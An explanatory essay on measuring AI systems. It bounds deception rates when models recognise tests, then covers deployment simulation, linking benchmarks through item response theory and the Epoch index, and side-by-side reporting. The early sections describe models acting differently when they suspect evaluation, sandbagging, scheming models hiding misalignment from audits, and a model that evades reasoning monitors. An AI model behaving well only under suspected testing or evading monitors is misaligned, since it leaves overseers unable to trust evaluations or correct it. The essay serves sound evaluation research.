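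*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, one person's study of 32,000 runs, found that a prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than signs of evaluation awareness in the written reasoning did. Two models that express suspicion equally often in their reasoning may therefore be affected by that suspicion to different degrees.

Models also mistake real use for tests. In 2025, researchers gave nine models transcripts from tests and from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model scored 0.95 at telling the two apart in transcripts of agents, where 0.5 is guessing, but that all nine labelled too many transcripts as tests. A model that behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as a test would therefore also behave well in some real use, so its deception rate in real use would be lower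 than its rate in situations it classifies as real.

### How much recognition can hide

Suppose testers can identify every run in which a model recognised the test, and the model deceived nobody in those runs. Let d be the share of all runs with deception and r the share in which the model recognised the test. How often would the model have deceived if it had never recognised the test?

Nobody knows what it would have done in the recognised runs. If it would have been honest in all of them, the rate stays at d. If it would have deceived in all of them, the rate is d + r. The true rate lies somewhere in between:

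d ≤ rate without recognition ≤ d + r

| | Observed deception (d) | Recognised runs (r) | Possible rate without recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 50% | 2% to 52% |
| Model B | 5% | 5% | 5% to 10% |

A's range contains the whole of B's, so A could be more honest than B, equally honest or far less honest, even though A would look more honest in a table of observed rates. The test ranks the models only on how they behaved when A recognised half the runs as tests.

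GPT-5.5 showed almost no sandbagging in Apollo's test, but the reviewers found signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the relevant samples. If those signs are accurate, the sandbagging rate without that awareness could be anywhere from about 0% to about 52%.

If a model also deceives in runs that it recognises as tests, the lower end of the range falls below the observed rate, because recognition may have caused that deception, as the Anthropic experiment suggests it can. Suppose a model recognises 30% of runs as tests and deceives in 10% of all runs, 4% where it recognised the test and 6% where it didn't. Without recognition, its rate could be as low as 6%, if it would have deceived in none of the runs it recognised, or as high as 36%, if it would have deceived in all of them.

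### Are these bounds too wide to be useful?

One objection is that almost any result fits inside such a range. When a model recognises half the runs, the range is 50 points wide, and running the test another 10,000 times won't narrow it. To reach the top of its range, A would also have to have deceived in every run it recognised, which would be rather strange given that it deceived in only 4% of the runs it didn't recognise (2% of all runs, since it didn't recognise half of them).

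Some evidence also suggests that evaluations can remain informative even when models are highly aware of being tested. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, the models that did better in the evaluation tended to do better in production. This evidence is limited to six models from one company, and the test and production situations were only roughly matched.

Testers can narrow the ranges if they are willing to assume something about the recognised runs. The simplest assumption is that the model would have deceived at the same rate there as in the others. The estimate is then

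d / (1 − r)

which gives 4% for A and 5.3% for B, so A is more honest after all. A weaker assumption is that the rate in the recognised runs would have been at most k times the rate in the others:

| Assumption | Model A | Model B | More honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 2% to 52% | 5% to 10% | unsettled |
| k = 3 | 2% to 8% | 5% to 5.8% | unsettled |
| k = 1.25 | 2% to 4.5% | 5% to 5.3% | A |
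| Same rate | 4% | 5.3% | A |

The ranges stop overlapping when k is below 1.5. (This ignores chance, which would widen all the ranges.) Anyone who claims that A is more honest is therefore assuming that the scenarios A recognised would have tempted it less than 1.5 times as much as those it didn't. That assumption seems risky, because a blatant temptation is easier to recognise as a trap and may also be harder to resist. But it is specific enough to test, for example by rewriting the scenarios A recognised until it no longer does.

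How far testers can reasonably narrow the bounds depends on what they are worried about. If a model misleads users out of carelessness, it may well behave similarly whether or not it recognises a test. A scheming model would behave well precisely when it recognised a test, so assuming similar behaviour rules out the danger in advance, and the upper bound is the relevant figure. Redwood Research argues that if models are often aware of audits and can strategically hide their misalignment, we shouldn't expect to catch them even if they are coherently misaligned.

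Redwood suggests measuring whether models have the abilities they would need to hide a plan, such as noticing an audit and working out what a monitor looks for. If a model can't hide a plan even when testers ask it to, a high hidden rate becomes much less plausible. This argument is getting harder to make because, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

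### Making tests harder to recognise

Lowering r is better than making assumptions about it. If a more realistic version of the test cut A's share of recognised runs from 50% to 5% and the observed rate rose to 4%, A's range would shrink to between 4% and 9%. That range would still overlap B's 5% to 10%, so A and B could not be ranked, but a large gap between them would no longer be possible.

Deployment simulation is the most promising method so far. A developer takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue from the same point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use, but more often in traditional evaluations. In 8 of 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation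 predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. It also predicted rates better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases where the researchers could compare them.

Simulation is harder when the model being tested is an agent, because another model has to generate the responses from its tools. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. Two models can differ in how often they detect it, so testers would have to report r for both.

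Using the same conversations for every model removes differences in users and tasks, which make ordinary production data hard to compare. But the conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't access such data. A company can therefore use this method to compare its own models. An outside institute comparing two companies' models usually has to build its own scenarios, and either model may detect that they are artificial.

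## Joining different evaluations on one scale, or reporting them side by side

Two AI systems often have no test in common, so comparing them means relating scores on one test to scores on another. Statisticians call this linking. It has a long history in educational testing, because universities have to compare applicants who sat different exams.

### How strong a link can be

| Link | What it gives | Example |
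|---|---|---|
| Equating | Interchangeable scores | Spring and autumn versions of one exam |
| Concordance | Matched scores within one population | The SAT and the ACT, two American admissions tests |
| Prediction | A best guess at one score from another | Guessing university grades from an exam score |

To build a concordance between two tests, testers take a group with results on both and match the scores reached by the same share of the group. If 30% of the group score at least 80 on one test and 30% score at least 65 on the other, then 80 corresponds to 65. A different group could give a different match.

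A formula that predicts scores on one test from scores on another can't be reversed to predict the first from the second. Suppose the correlation between two tests is 0.8. The best guess for someone one standard deviation above average on the first test is 0.8 standard deviations above average on the second. But the best guess for someone 0.8 standard deviations above average on the second test is 0.64 above average on the first, not 1.

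Equating has the strictest conditions. The testing literature usually includes these four:

- **Same construct.** Both tests measure the same ability.
- **Equal reliability.** Both are equally precise. Otherwise, weak candidates would do better to choose the noisier test, where they have more chance of a lucky pass.
- **Symmetry.** Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
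- **Same result in every subgroup.** The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers it comes from.

METR's software time horizon and AISI's hacking time horizon are both in hours, but they aren't interchangeable. They measure different abilities, since METR's tasks are mostly software engineering and machine learning. They are probably not equally precise for strong models either, because AISI's suite has far fewer long tasks. If testers convert scores between the two scales using a concordance instead of a prediction, the conversion can be symmetric, meaning that a score converted to the other scale and back returns to its original value.

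The subgroup condition probably fails too. AISI's usual token limit lowers the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, so a conversion based on older models would be wrong for newer ones. METR and AISI could still build a concordance from models both have tested, but it would apply only to similar models.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. (Google DeepMind, whose models are in the data, paid for the research, and two of its staff are among the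 authors.)

The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = sigmoid(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The sigmoid is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), reverses it:

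logit(score) = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, and 19% on FrontierMath. In logits, these scores are 1.27 and −1.45. If the two tests have equal slopes, FrontierMath is 2.7 logits harder, and a model that scored 50% on OTIS Mock AIME should score about 6% on FrontierMath.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI says the index can compare models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

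Comparing models that were run on different tests depends on other models that were run on several of those tests. If one group of models had been run only on coding tests and another only on biology tests, you could add 1 to every capability and difficulty in the coding group without changing any predicted score. The data would therefore not show which group was more capable. For this reason, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

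The software may produce an answer even when the link between evaluations is missing. Hardy and colleagues, who fitted a related model to agent leaderboards, warn that statistical assumptions can generate estimates for weakly connected results but can't replace the missing evidence. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index with hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few results connect these tests to the public data, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

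### Comparing two systems through a third

Suppose system A has taken only test 1, system B has taken only test 2, and system C has taken both.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | not tested |
| System B | not tested | 70% |
| System C | 50% | 60% |

C did better on test 2, which suggests that test 2 is easier and that A's 70% is worth more than B's. In logits, 70% is 0.85, 60% is 0.41 and 50% is 0. If both tests have a slope of 1, then

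A − C = 0.85 − 0 = 0.85

B − C = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

A − B = 0.85 − 0.44 = 0.41

A leads B by 0.41 logits. On a test where B scored 50%, A would score about 60%.

Now suppose C had a larger token budget than B on test 2, and would have scored only 45% with B's budget. The logit of 45% is −0.20, so B's lead over C becomes 1.05 and B leads A by 0.20. Correcting C's score has reversed the order of A and B, even though their own scores haven't changed.

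The assumption of equal slopes matters just as much. If the slope of test 2 were 0.5 instead of 1, B's lead over C would be 0.44/0.5, or 0.88, and B would be very slightly ahead of A. One shared system isn't enough to check the assumption, because estimating the relative slope requires at least two systems that have taken both tests.

A chain is also noisier than a direct comparison because it uses four scores instead of two. The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(N × p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of questions. With 100 questions per test, the standard error of A's lead is 0.42, slightly more than the lead of 0.41. Each test would need over 400 questions for that lead to reach the usual 95% threshold.

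Adding more shared systems reduces noise but doesn't remove an error that affects all of them. If every shared system had an unusually large budget on test 2, averaging over ten of them would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Such mismatches are hard to avoid. Ho and colleagues say that the results Epoch collects from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same harness for every model on a benchmark, though Epoch's own tests use consistent set-ups.

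### When one capability score is not enough

The formula gives each model a single capability value, which implies that a model that is better on one benchmark is better on all of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and chose a single value for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

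The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho et al. cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly general capability, and the other is "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding but weakness in vision and mathematics.

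Specialisation can bias a chain. If C is a Claude model and test 2 is a coding test, C's high score makes the test look easier than it is for other models, so B's score looks less impressive than it should.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any evidence. The benchmarks Ho and colleagues used probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could have a high ECI without being especially good at, say, troubleshooting virology experiments.

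Combining tests helps, though, when a claim is about average performance across many kinds of task. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. A model's strengths and weaknesses on each benchmark partly cancel out in the average.

### Turning an index into hours

An index value has no obvious meaning, so people often convert it into a time horizon. Naam did this when he projected METR-style horizons for newer models. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula for the conversion:

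horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. It predicts the horizon but does not equate the two scales, and its predictions are better for some models than for others. The table compares horizons calculated from Ho and colleagues' published capability values with METR's estimates from the original suite.

| Model | Predicted (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) |
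|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The predictions are too long for the two newer OpenAI models and too short for both Claude models. GPT-5's predicted horizon is 4.2 times Claude Opus 4's, but METR measured a ratio of only 1.6. The subgroup condition is meant to detect this kind of failure. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the reasoning settings behind the two columns may differ. Still, the conversion is off by a factor of two for one model and by a factor of 1.3 in the other direction for another, so it can't settle a close comparison.

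### Why index values change

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch periodically updates the set of results used to calculate the index. Each update can change a model's value even if nobody has retested the model, because new results alter the estimated difficulty of the tests it took.

The choice of scale can also change the values. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is arbitrary and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose new data lowered the estimate for GPT-5 enough to shrink the gap between those two by 10%, and no other estimate changed. Each point would then represent a smaller difference in capability, and a model at 160 would move to about 163. Two index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same edition.

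Additional data changed an estimate of Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, using Anthropic's version of the index. METR, which had access to results for unreleased models, estimated 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 1.7, so the two estimates are compatible, but someone who didn't know about the extra models might think that progress had sped up again between the two reports.

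An index score needs a margin of error as much as a single test score does. Epoch AI gives o3 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). If the errors are independent, o3's lead is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to establish which model ranks higher. Epoch could account for the errors the two scores share by calculating the uncertainty of the gap directly.

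The size of a gap is harder to interpret than its direction. Epoch's FAQ says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. This objection has good mathematical support, because stretching the top half of the capability scale and reshaping the sigmoid to match would leave every predicted score unchanged. The models would also stay in the same order, but progress at the top would look faster. The data can't show which scale is right unless we accept the sigmoid as the correct shape.

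### Why deception rates fit this method poorly

In the earlier example, model A deceived less often than model B under low pressure but more often under high pressure. A single "honesty score" can't reproduce this, because the formula requires the model with the higher score to do better at both pressure levels. Capability tests also produce such reversals, but general capability usually explains most of the differences between models on those tests. Nobody has shown that a general honesty factor does the same for honesty tests.

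The link between two deception tests is also weaker, because a shared model may interpret them differently. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that guessed a test's purpose correctly had a success rate of 61.3%, against 22.8% for models that mistook it for another kind of test, a gap of about 1.7 logits. If C guessed right throughout one test and wrong throughout the other, a gap of that size could shift a chain by four times A's lead in the example above. Using older shared models may not help, since newer models tend to recognise tests more often.

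Very low rates cause a further problem, because a model that deceives nobody in 100 runs has a logit of minus infinity. Ho and colleagues avoid infinities by fitting the scores directly, rather than their logits, but the tenfold difference between deception rates of 0.1% and 1% would then hardly affect the result.

A single scale might work for a narrow family of scenarios, such as those in which a sales agent has information about a fault in a product. Testers would have to show that scenarios which lead to more misbehaviour in one model also lead to more in the others, and that the models identify the scenarios as tests at about the same rate.

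### Reporting results without a common scale

When tests can't be linked well enough to put their results on one scale, testers can report the results side by side. A table can give each combination of system and set-up its own row and each quantity its own column, which keeps different units, such as hours and percentages, separate. If the result depends on the budget, a curve showing results across budgets is better than a single number. Where the evidence doesn't show which of two systems ranks higher, the pair stays unranked.

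OpenAI lists what an outside tester's report should contain, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The right-hand column gives examples of how much each item can matter.

| Item | What to report | What can depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards | The leader in a shared harness may not lead when both systems are at their best |
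| Tasks | Enough detail to show which skills or failures the test covers | In the invented research teams, a different mix of tasks moved one agent's average from 38% to 59% |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, with cost per success where it applies | One model's hacking horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with more tokens |
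| Elicitation | How the harness drew out the result, and how close the test is to the broader claim | Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with HAL's harness |
| Validity checks | How testers looked for cheating, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and awareness, and what they did about confirmed cases | GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 after a review for cheating |

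OpenAI's list leaves out human baselines and margins of error, and comparisons often need both. Results for each task would also help, because readers could then compare two systems on the same tasks or recalculate an average with different weights.

Good reporting can show that two set-ups differ, but testers have to agree on methods beforehand to make them the same. Developers could adopt one procedure for each public test and publish results for current and older models together. Or an independent body could run every model in a standard set-up, and also in the developer's own harness if the developer wants. OpenAI already asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, which provides a common baseline only for OpenAI's models.

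An agreed method will still have to change as models improve. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, updates its tests every few years, and its ratings from different periods aren't directly comparable. AI testers can connect old and new results by rerunning old models on the new tests, which is much easier than crash-testing a discontinued car. If each institute also ran the same few open models on its private tests, the results would link those tests without anyone having to share the questions. Open models suit this because every institute can keep the same version, but the institutes would need to match harnesses and budgets for the link to be reliable.

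### A sample table

A short side-by-side report of results from METR, AISI and Apollo Research might look like this:

| System | Set-up | 50% time horizon | Complete attacks | Correct answers despite a reason to fail | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | METR's software tasks, cheating counts as failure | about 6 hours | – | – | About 13 hours before review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's software tasks, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | – | – | About 71 or over 270 hours under other rules |
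| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's software tasks | at least 16 hours | – | – | Lower bound, at the edge of the suite |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | – | 3 of 10 | – | 95% interval 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | – | 6 of 10 | – | 95% interval 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's sandbagging tests | – | – | 99.6% to 100% | Signs of test awareness in 52% of samples |

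In the horizon column, Mythos Preview is probably ahead of GPT-5.4, since even its lower bound is more than twice GPT-5.4's horizon. Mythos Preview and Sol are unranked relative to each other because Sol's interval includes 16 hours and its estimate depends heavily on the scoring rule. The two versions of Mythos Preview are also unranked on The Last Ones.

GPT-5.5 can't be ranked against any other system in the table because no other system has a result in its column. A dash means the table has no result, not a score of zero. A full version of the table would also give the token limits and harnesses for METR's rows.

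### Do decision-makers need one number?

The case for a single index is reasonable. A government minister or a company's board may have an afternoon to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a table with six columns and a list of cautions is hard to act on. If testers won't combine the results, someone with less expertise probably will, and may do it badly.

Most safety decisions, however, depend on whether a system has passed a threshold, and its rank doesn't answer that. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 80 on any of three tests:

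| | Hacking | Biology | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Model B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

B has the higher average, but only A needs the safeguards. A's rank could also fall from first to fifth because competitors released better models, without A becoming any less dangerous.

A threshold gives decision-makers the simple answer they want, as long as "we don't know yet" is an allowed answer. Most scores are lower bounds, so this is the right answer when a system hasn't clearly crossed the threshold but testers can't rule out that it would with better elicitation. The board should then ask for more tests or act as if the system had crossed the threshold.

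A single number can also be simple but miss most of what matters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A common measure that developers can't easily inflate with a better harness would be useful. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores vary with the data and with how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI's own graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and can do far more.

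A general index is more useful for deciding when to test. A developer could run its full set of hacking and biology tests whenever a new model's index was a few points above that of the last model given those tests. If the index overstated the new model's abilities, the developer would have paid for some unnecessary tests. The more serious risk is that a model improves a lot at hacking but hardly at all elsewhere, so its index rises too little to trigger the full tests. The developer should therefore also run a short hacking test on every new model, whatever its index.
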